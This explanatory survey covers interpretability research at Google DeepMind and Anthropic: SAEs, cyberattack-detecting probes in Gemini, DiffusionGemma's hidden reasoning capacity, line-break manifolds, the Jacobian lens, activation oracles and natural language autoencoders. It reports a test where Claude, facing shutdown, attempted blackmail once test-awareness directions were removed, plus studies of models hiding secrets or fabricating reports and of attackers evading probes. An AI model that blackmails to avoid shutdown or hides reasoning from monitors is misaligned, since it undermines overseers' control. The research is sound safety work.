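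Other defenders of SAEs care more about discovery, since an SAE needs no labels. When a commenter made this point about the MIT paper, another researcher replied that the results matter little to people who want SAEs only for discovery. He had hoped SAEs would be more broadly useful.

Both teams noticed problems in their datasets through SAEs, so the case for using SAEs for discovery is stronger than the final scores suggest. The students later showed that logistic regression could reveal the same problems, but by then they knew what to look for. They also found SAEs considerably easier to use because websites already offer searchable descriptions of the units. A fairer test would give two groups an unfamiliar dataset, let only one use SAEs, and compare what they found in a fixed time. Kantamneni and Engels suggested a similar benchmark.

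Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems. He saw more value in cases where no data can distinguish good reasoning from bad. For instance, a model that reports its own beliefs and one that repeats people's beliefs back to them may give the same answers throughout training.

Google DeepMind's decision did not become the consensus. Anthropic still publishes research on SAEs, and researchers on its fellowship programme called them "a valuable tool" in an article in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

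### The pragmatic turn

Engels joined Nanda's colleagues at Google DeepMind after the SAE decision. In late 2025 he was the second of eight authors on the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which turned the reasoning behind that decision into a general policy. The statement describes a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". The team now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and favours those where it has an advantage over other researchers. It measures its progress on proxy tasks, such as detecting harmful prompts, which researchers can test today in place of goals they can't test yet.

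The statement also recommends what Google DeepMind calls "method minimalism". Researchers should first try prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, training a probe or steering it by adding a direction to its activations. They should develop a new method only if these fail. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from Anthropic. When researchers there studied whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

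This is quite different from Tegmark's plan to turn networks into provably safe code. Nanda no longer sees a way to reliably understand what AI systems are thinking and believes the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. If he is right, interpretability can help catch dangerous behaviour but can't provide the guarantee Tegmark wants.

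The policy also leaves less room for the open-ended play with toy models that Ziming Liu recommends. Google DeepMind still allows projects that start from curiosity, but it advises researchers to limit the time they spend on them, start in a setting that is likely to be useful, and check what they learn on a proxy task. Kantamneni and Tegmark's work, for example, explained much of how language models add numbers without trying to improve anything. To meet the new standard, it would need an experiment showing that the helix helps someone predict or correct a model's mistakes better than a simpler method does.

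Critics think this standard will exclude valuable research. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods take extra effort, and that if researchers compare them only with easier methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that improves a score will survive, whether or not anyone understands the model better.

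The complaint is partly right, because a proxy task rewards prediction and a good predictor can be opaque. But researchers can also go wrong without one. They spent more than a year improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, and the students found little sign that this had made SAEs better for probing.

The students followed most of these rules in their paper nine months before the team published them. They used a practical task and simple baselines, and they accepted a negative result. Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they had learned the importance of strong baselines from the project, so they may have picked up this habit from Nanda rather than at MIT.

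### Probes in Gemini

Engels's work on Google's own products shows what the policy means in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect when someone asks Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Companies train models to refuse such requests, but the training isn't reliable enough, so they also monitor what users ask. A second language model can do the monitoring, but this may double the cost of running the service. A probe is much cheaper because it uses activations the first model has already computed.

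Attacks are difficult to detect because most prompts about computer security are harmless. People ask how a famous data breach happened or want a model to check their code for weaknesses. The researchers therefore scored each detector by a weighted average of its errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. A false alarm on a harmless security question counts less than either.

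Probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones. Adding long prompts to the training data solved much of this but made training take 22 times as much compute. The alternative was to change how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens. The baseline was the attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues credit to the MIT paper. It averages scores over the whole prompt, while the version they selected for further tests averages them over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

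| Detector | Weighted test error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to classify the prompt | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 2.38% |
| Best probe from an automated search | 2.53% |
| Selected probe, with ten-token windows | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts only | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, asked to classify the prompt | 3.71% |
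| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 6.18% |

The selected probe performed nearly as well as the larger language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Because of the weighting, its 2.64% mostly reflects false alarms on ordinary traffic, not the share of attacks it missed. On short prompts that asked for help with an attack, it missed 8.58%, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. One version of this arrangement outperformed Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

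Engels wrote the first draft of the paper and ran the automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. He started the search from an attention probe, the design he and Kantamneni had introduced at MIT. After about 2,500 attempts, the search had closed roughly half of the gap between that probe's performance and the best result the researchers thought possible.

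The findings informed the probes that Google has since put into Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the new designs don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them, and that the study covers only what users type, not the model's replies.

At MIT, the group often followed a probe with a causal intervention. Kramár and colleagues didn't need to, because their probe is useful as long as it recognises attacks in new conditions, even if it relies on something that doesn't affect Gemini's answer.

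### Research that leaves the activations alone

Some of Engels's recent work hardly resembles mechanistic interpretability. In mid-2026 the team published a series of informal updates within about a week. *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, a list on the forum LessWrong, names him as a co-author of three. One is about agents that look for differences in behaviour between two models. Another traces most of Gemini's safety-related properties to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The third is about why simple ways of filtering those examples fail to remove unwanted properties.

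These questions are about what training does to a model's behaviour, and researchers can study them by changing the data and observing the result. The pragmatic policy explicitly allows this, since under it researchers start from a safety problem and are free to choose their method.

### A model that revises its whole answer

The 2026 paper that Engels led is closer to his MIT work. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a Google model that starts with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together over up to 48 steps, rather than writing from left to right.

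This might make the model harder to monitor. An ordinary reasoning model has to write down its intermediate steps as words, and people or other models can read them. DiffusionGemma also passes a vector for each position from one step to the next. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the vectors that represent the tokens in its vocabulary, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it currently gives them, then the vector it passes on is

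s = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …

Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to "Portugal" as the next word to fill in and 30% to "Spain". The canvas shows only one word, but the vector contains both possibilities, so the model can keep "Spain" as a candidate without showing it.

To measure how much reasoning could be hidden in this way, Engels and colleagues used a quantity called opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between two points that people can read. For Gemma 4, the ordinary model with the same basic architecture, the upper bound was 21,235. For DiffusionGemma it was 608,016, or 28.6 times as much, if nobody can read the vectors. If people can read them, the figure drops to 23,571, only 1.1 times as much. (The larger figure assumes all 48 steps, and in practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16.)

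The key question was therefore whether the vectors could be read. The researchers replaced each one with a version that kept the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the others. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, and did equally well when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%.

They then used 800 prompts from real users to see which tokens these were. Most tokens above the 3% threshold were the word that ended up in that position, a word that ended up nearby, or something similar. The top eight were harder to interpret, because late in the process the model often gives one token almost all the probability and the other seven are close to arbitrary.

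This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't need hidden information for tasks like these, though the model might still use it on harder ones. Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on this model's design, which keeps the vectors close to those of real words. Different training, such as a lot of reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers, could make later models more opaque.

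The experiment has the same logic as the group's interventions at MIT, but differs in how much the researchers tried to explain. They distinguish being able to read each step from understanding how the model gets from one step to the next, which they call algorithmic transparency. Their case studies offer only initial evidence on the second problem, for instance that the model sometimes settles later parts of an answer before earlier ones. They report more on the practical question of what monitors can learn from the model's output. In their tests, monitors could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's.

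## What has Wes Gurnee's work at Anthropic kept from MIT?

Gurnee has stayed closer to his earlier research than Engels has. He still looks for simple mathematical structure in a model's activations, then edits them to see how the output changes. But he now studies Anthropic's commercial models with a large team, and his latest paper covers both how a model stores facts and how it reasons.

In March 2025, a month after Gurnee received his PhD, his team published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, with Jack Lindsey as first author and Gurnee as second. The team used circuit tracing, which produces an **attribution graph** for a single prompt. The graph shows which features in the model strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output. The features come from SAEs or similar networks, and the researchers estimate the links between them by treating the model as roughly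 linear on that prompt. They found, for example, that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them.

### Counting characters

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model trained on them has to learn when to start a new line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The manifolds are smooth curves or surfaces formed by the model's activations. All seven authors were at Anthropic, and the core contributors were Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and Joshua Batson.

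A language model can't see when a line is nearly full, as a person can, because it receives only a list of tokens without their lengths. It has to count the characters since the last line break, infer the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space. In the paper's main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit, and Haiku gives a line break a probability of 0.79.

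Michaud and colleagues had come across the same skill at MIT. One of the 400 groups of tokens from their search for quanta consisted of line breaks in text of fixed width. Gurnee and colleagues cite this result and thank Michaud for comments on their draft.

They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku put the line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width. A linear probe also predicted the character count from an early layer with an R² of 0.985, which might suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line.

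The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions contained 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix from one angle. Ten features covered the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65.

The curve bends through six dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinct while taking up little room. On a straight line, 150 counts would either be too close together to tell apart or stretch over an enormous range, and giving each count its own dimension would use up 150 dimensions. A side effect of the curve is what the researchers call ringing, where a count's similarity to others falls below zero a short distance away, then rises again further along.

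They explain ringing with a simplified model in which the counts lie on a ring and each should resemble only its neighbours. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the strongest sine and cosine waves, and dropping the rest produces the ringing. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for ordinary numbers is also made largely of sines and cosines, though its periods suit decimal digits. Haiku's curve is only roughly a sum of waves, partly because its features cover wider ranges at higher counts.

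### Rotating the count

The model checks whether a line is nearly full by using an attention head to compare the current count with the line width, which it stores at the previous line break. For any two tokens, an attention head transforms each activation with a matrix, then takes the dot product of the results to determine how much information to move between the tokens.

A version with one circle shows how this works. Put the count i at the angle w·i and the width k at the angle w·k. If the head rotates the count forward by the equivalent of ε characters, the dot product is

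cos(w · (k − i − ε))

which is largest when exactly ε characters are left. Suppose each character is worth 2° and ε is 8. The count 42 starts at 84° and moves to 100°, which is where the width 50 lies. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break, and this activates features for an approaching edge. The same rotation works for every line width. It would be impossible if the model stored each quantity as a single number, because the product of two numbers just grows as either one grows.

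One head isn't precise enough. The first one they studied gave similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. Other heads in the same layer rotate the count by different amounts, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values that matter. Near the end of the model, the space left and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real data this boundary had an AUC of 0.91.

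The count itself also comes from several heads working together. Roughly, they estimate the number of tokens since the last line break, multiply by four characters per token, and correct for tokens that are unusually long or short.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account in three ways. When they removed the dimensions that hold the count, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count c:

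new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for c

Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

For the last test, the researchers used what they knew about the heads to disrupt the model's predictions. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attend instead to "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminum example, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect on the prediction. The few that seriously disrupted it were mostly from code, and strings that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to disrupt it more. This is strong evidence for the account, because the researchers derived the test from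 the mechanism.

Gurnee and his coauthors can't fully explain how Haiku does the task. They don't know how it combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it can do the task.

### Compared with the circles and helices

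| | Weekdays and months | Whole numbers | Characters in a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Engels and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Gurnee and colleagues |
| Shape | Circle | Generalised helix | Rippled curve in six dimensions |
| How they found it | Searched groups of SAE features | Compared activations for different numbers | Used features from an attribution graph, then averaged activations |
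| What the model does with it | Stores the day or month, though at least one model does the arithmetic elsewhere | Adds, by a step that the study could not identify | Rotates the count to compare it with the width |
| Main intervention | Move one day to another day's place | Replace a number's activation with the formula's version | Replace one count's average with another's |

The interventions are much the same, but the line-breaking study explains more of the computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find the multiplication that the Clock algorithm requires. Comparing two angles requires a similar one:

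cos(wk − wi) = cos wk · cos wi + sin wk · sin wi

Attention heads compute products like these for every pair of tokens, so the line-breaking task may simply have been easier to explain.

Character counts are also a better example of a continuous shape than weekdays, which turned out to behave more like seven separate states. Only two or three of the ten features are active at a time, and their relative strengths reproduce the 150 average activations well.

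In most of the MIT work, researchers chose a property such as latitude or truth and trained a probe for it. Gurnee and colleagues started this way too, but they report that it worked poorly. They hadn't realised that the model keeps the count separate from the line width, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. They made progress after looking at features that nobody had labelled in advance.

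This supports the argument that SAEs and similar tools are useful for discovery, even if they make poor classifiers. But the features broke one smooth curve into many pieces, and the researchers needed geometry to describe it more simply. They say their study proves that such structures exist, and that the field still needs methods to find them automatically.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Gurnee was the first of 16 authors on a much broader paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026). They studied which of a model's internal representations the model can put into words. Kantamneni is also an author, and Engels and Nanda gave feedback. Lindsey supervised the project and came up with its method, the Jacobian lens, with Gurnee. Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

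Suppose a researcher slightly changes the activation at one layer and one token. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that token and later ones, and with them the words the model is likely to produce. For small changes this relationship is close to linear, so a matrix, called the Jacobian, can describe it. The researchers computed this matrix for 1,000 passages of text and took the average:

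J = average of ∂(final activation at t′) / ∂(activation at t), for all t′ ≥ t

where t and t′ are positions in the text. Each layer has its own J. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J, rescale it, and apply W, the matrix with which the model converts its final activation into word scores:

word scores = W · rescale(J · h)

The result is a ranked list of tokens, mostly words or parts of words. The method depends on averaging across contexts, because in a single passage an activation may make "Paris" more likely for reasons specific to that passage. The average keeps the effects that the activation tends to have in any context, so it identifies words the model is disposed to output when they become relevant.

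An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W directly. It works reasonably well in late layers but often gives gibberish in earlier ones. On prompts with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens found that step more reliably than the logit lens, even when the researchers averaged over only ten passages. Unlike an ordinary probe, the Jacobian lens needs no labels and covers every token in the model's vocabulary.

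The lens gives one direction per token, which is more directions than the activations have dimensions, so every activation can be reproduced by some combination of them. The researchers therefore combine only a few at a time, usually up to 25, with no negative weights. The activations these combinations can reproduce make up the **J-space**. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space never accounts for more than about a tenth of its variance.

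### Five tests of a workspace

The researchers compare the J-space with the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory. According to this theory, many specialised systems in the brain work in parallel without our awareness, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that they can all read. People can report this information, call it to mind deliberately, reason with it and use it for new purposes, while routine processing carries on without it. The researchers looked for these five properties in Claude.

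To test reporting, they asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. This isn't very surprising, since the lens picks out directions by their effect on future words.

The test of deliberate control had less predictable results. Claude was instructed to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", though neither number appeared in the text. Telling Claude to ignore a concept also made the concept appear more often than not mentioning it.

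To test reasoning, they used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps like this produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. They took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answers did, which suggests that the spider direction doesn't just encode the answer "8".

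Such results don't show that the J-space is special, because other directions for the same concept might work equally well. The researchers therefore used another method, based on average activations, to find a direction for each concept, and split that direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. They also repeated the swaps with the outside part while holding the concept's J-space values fixed.

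| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item among the top five answers | Reasoning: new answer in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part of the concept outside it | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside it, with the J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside accounted for only 6% to 7% of the concept's variance in the reporting test and about 10% to 15% in the reasoning test. This is the paper's best evidence that a small share of the activations has a particular function.

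The evidence for flexible use is weaker. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes swapping "France" for "China", after which Claude gave China's capital, language, continent and currency. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

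The last property is that routine tasks bypass the workspace. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

They then returned to line breaking. While Claude wrapped text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked Claude how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model seems to use its curved representation of the count to break lines, but needs the J-space to report the count. This experiment used only eleven passages, and the Spanish one only eight.

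In a larger test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a range of layers. Claude could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but in the strongest version of the test, its accuracy on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

The distinction between flexible and automatic tasks is still vague. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that "automatic" could mean "independent of the J-space", but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition. They acknowledge they can't predict which tasks will need it. The lens also misses concepts that have no single-token name and doesn't show how the concepts it lists relate to one another.

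### From reading to changing behaviour

The method has practical uses even if the comparison with the brain is wrong. In one safety test, Claude plays an email assistant that learns that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model often stated that it was being tested. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test was one reason for its good behaviour, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

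They also tried to change what the J-space contains. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles relevant to the situation. They did not train it on how to do the tasks, but its average dishonesty score on a test about made-up software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 is an open admission of the fabrication. Removing the lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. On a second test, of deception, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing such directions raised it only to 0.23, so part of the effect must have another explanation.

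### Function and experience

The paper's main claim is that only some of the information in the model is available for report and reasoning. The researchers take no position on the separate question of whether the model experiences anything.

When the researchers removed the strongest lens directions while Claude described its stream of consciousness, the text stayed coherent but became flat and mechanical. The same happened when Claude described another person's feelings. The J-space therefore helps produce language about experience in general, and the result isn't evidence that Claude has experiences of its own.

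Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) respond from the perspectives of neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of workspace theory that inspired the paper. They call the result a landmark, but the first draft of their commentary raised several objections, and the Anthropic team ran new experiments in response.

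Their most important objection concerned "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the human workspace. To test for it, the team blended the vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the blend. In layers beyond a little over a third of the way through the model, the activation switched sharply from one country to the other.

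This answers only part of the objection, because the switch also appeared in the whole activation, where it was somewhat slower than in the J-space. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar pattern with weekdays in Llama. Sharp switching may be common in language models whether or not they have a workspace.

Dehaene and Naccache also thought a capacity of about 25 concepts was high, since people can hold three or four items in working memory. The team gave Claude lists of unrelated words and found only about six of the words in the J-space at a time, with one or two in any layer.

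In another test, adapted from research on conscious control, Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the France direction from the earlier workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but when it was supposed to name a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often. In this case, the model seems to need the concept in the J-space to hold back the obvious answer.

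Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of information is nothing more than having it enter the workspace, so they don't accept a sharp line between function and experience. They still advise caution about comparing Claude with people, because it has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations, and none of the self-sustaining activity found in the brain. Their essay is not entirely independent of the project, since they discussed the work with Lindsey over several rounds and Dehaene acknowledges using Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft.

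Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and two co-authors, who study the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, separate the question of whether language models have a functional workspace from the question of whether they have experiences. They call the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced so far. But they remain very uncertain whether these models have experiences, and they have doubts about parts of the case for a functional workspace. Nanda's contribution to the collection includes an independent replication of some of the results on an open model.

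### What carried over

Gurnee's work at Anthropic most clearly resembles his MIT research in its choice of quantities with a known right answer. A researcher can look up a city's latitude, count the characters in a line, or work out that the animal in the riddle is a spider. The tools are still mostly linear, and in both Anthropic papers the researchers read the activations and then try to change them.

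The interventions have become much more thorough. The France and China experiment comes close to a test that Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 paper lacked, in which researchers change the model's internal representation of a place and then ask it several questions about that place. But the experiment swaps one country's name for another rather than changing a place's location.

Geometry is central to the line-breaking paper but less so to the later one, which focuses more on which directions matter than on the shape they form. The later paper describes an activation with at most 25 directions out of a whole vocabulary. This resembles the chapter of Gurnee's thesis on small sets of neurons, which drew on Bertsimas's methods, so not everything he brought from MIT came from Tegmark's group.

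Comparisons with the brain are more prominent in his Anthropic work than in his 2023 paper with Tegmark. The line-breaking study likens its features to "place cells", which fire when an animal is in a particular location, and the 2026 paper takes its hypotheses from a theory of consciousness. The work still draws on physics, as the line-breaking study reproduces the ripples with a simulation of points that attract their neighbours and repel all others.

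Gurnee's 2023 paper had two authors and used models that anyone could download. At Anthropic, colleagues trained the feature dictionaries, built the software and ran parts of the analysis. The team could compare Claude before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, examine transcripts from the pre-release safety audit of Opus 4.6, and retrain a model to test an idea. Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude, but the team has released its code and a demonstration on open models, so other researchers can check whether the method works on other models.

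## What do Subhash Kantamneni and Samuel Marks work on at Anthropic?

Kantamneni and Marks have moved further from representation geometry than Gurnee has. Both worked on two methods that train a language model to describe in ordinary English what another model's activations contain. Anthropic already uses the second method to audit Claude models before release, so it matters whether the descriptions are true.

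### Models that behave alike

Marks leads Cognitive Oversight, part of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. The MATS page *Samuel Marks* describes the team's goal as overseeing AI systems by looking for anything suspicious in the processes behind their behaviour, instead of judging the behaviour alone. For example, the team wants to detect lies that aren't evident from a model's inputs and outputs. It studies both methods that read a model's internals and methods that don't, such as better ways to question a model about its motives.

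Marks had worked on parts of this problem before. He and Tegmark used probes to look for truth in a model's activations rather than in its answers. "Sparse Feature Circuits", which he wrote with Michaud, Bau and others, deals with a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, a classifier that uses gender gives the same answers as one that uses the job description, so nobody can tell them apart by testing them on similar data. MATS refers readers to his post on the general problem of distinguishing classifiers that behave identically.

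### Activation oracles

Reading unit descriptions one at a time is slow, and asking a question would be easier. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations. Adam Karvonen led the project as a MATS fellow, and Marks supervised it with Owain Evans of the research organisation Truthful AI. Kantamneni and two colleagues ran the experiments on Claude Haiku 3.5.

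An oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model that the researchers want to study. They run the target on some text and save one or more activations. Then they write a prompt for the oracle that contains a placeholder for each activation and a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" Early in the oracle's computation, they add the saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, after scaling v to the same length as h:

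new h = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling means that an oracle can accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations.

The training data had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions a model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true, which Marks had trained his probes to detect. In the third kind, the oracle had to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the saved activations in ordinary text. Researchers can make as many examples of this third kind as they like because nobody has to label them.

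Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to hide information. In one test, they used twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a test with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. The oracles' training had not included activations from models altered in this way, so it had generalized fairly well. In another test, researchers trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The Claude oracle got 35% of the facts right, and the oracles for open models got about 14%.

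An oracle will usually answer even when it lacks the information to, because nobody trained it to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), which Neel Nanda co-wrote, points out that an oracle can also reconstruct the original text from the activations and infer the answer from that text. A correct answer then doesn't show that the target had worked it out too. The secret words are a good test partly because they never appear in the text.

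The wording of the question can also suggest an answer. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, addresses this by not letting the auditing agent choose what to ask the oracle. The oracle instead answers the same default question five times at each token.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) dropped the question in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method while he was an Anthropic fellow. He, Kantamneni and Euan Ong are joint first authors, and Marks is the last author. They thank Gurnee for early conversations. Other researchers independently had similar ideas, and one of them, Chalnev, developed a closely related method at the same time.

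A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, except that it converts an activation into a passage of English and back instead of into a list of active units and back. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The target reads some text, and the researchers save its activation h at one token. They usually use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target, receives h in place of a word in its prompt. It writes an explanation z, made up of four or five short snippets.
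3. The reconstructor, another copy of the target that stops at the layer h came from, reads z and produces a vector h′. It never sees h or the original text.
4. The researchers compute the error ‖h − h′‖² and update both models to reduce it.

Updating the reconstructor is ordinary regression, with z as the input and h as the correct output. The verbaliser is harder to train because it chooses whole words, which can't be adjusted slightly to see how the error changes, so the researchers use reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that gave smaller errors.

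An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from the middle of a model in place of a word. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read many texts and describe what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these descriptions before starting the steps above. During those steps, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing from drifting too far from this starting point.

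They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

For example, if the average squared distance is 0.5 and the average error is 0.15, the result is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Initial training on Claude's descriptions typically gave 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

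### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false explanation

The error measures the difference between two vectors, not whether the explanation is true or even readable. The verbaliser and the reconstructor could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbaliser could also just copy the target's input text. It does quote some of it, but for most activations the preceding text is too long to fit in an explanation.

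A mostly accurate explanation with one important mistake is harder to rule out. In the earlier example, the activation is (10, 1), where the first number represents the prompt's topic and the second represents whether the user means harm. An explanation that gets the topic right but the intention wrong might lead to the reconstruction (10, −1). The squared error is 4, out of a squared length of 101, so the reconstruction looks about 96% correct.

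Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a more general argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. An auditor cares about the second claim, which could be false without making the reconstruction much worse. To test it, a researcher would have to change the activation and see whether the model stops softening bad news.

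Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one NLA for an open model by checking which of two explanations its reconstructor could use to get closer to the original activation. The NLA's own explanation did better in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other activations. It did better than copies of itself with one claim replaced by a false one only 60.2% of the time, which isn't clearly better than guessing, given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. The test assumes that the original explanation was true. If the replaced claim was already wrong, there was no reason to expect the original to do better.

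Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some sign that whether a claim is true matters. When they deleted single claims from explanations, removing true ones increased the error more than removing false ones, though the trend was noisy. Removing false claims related to the text also increased the error more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that they would expect this if claims help the reconstructor by being close to the right subject. Both sides agree that the experiment covered only claims about the text, which anyone can check, not claims about what the model was thinking.

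### How often are the explanations wrong?

The explanations often make false claims about the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations for nearby tokens, so they advise people to read for themes and repeated points.

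They also ran five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain, and the explanations revealed more of it as training went on. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test. A language model that could read the original text would do well on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that NLAs are needed.

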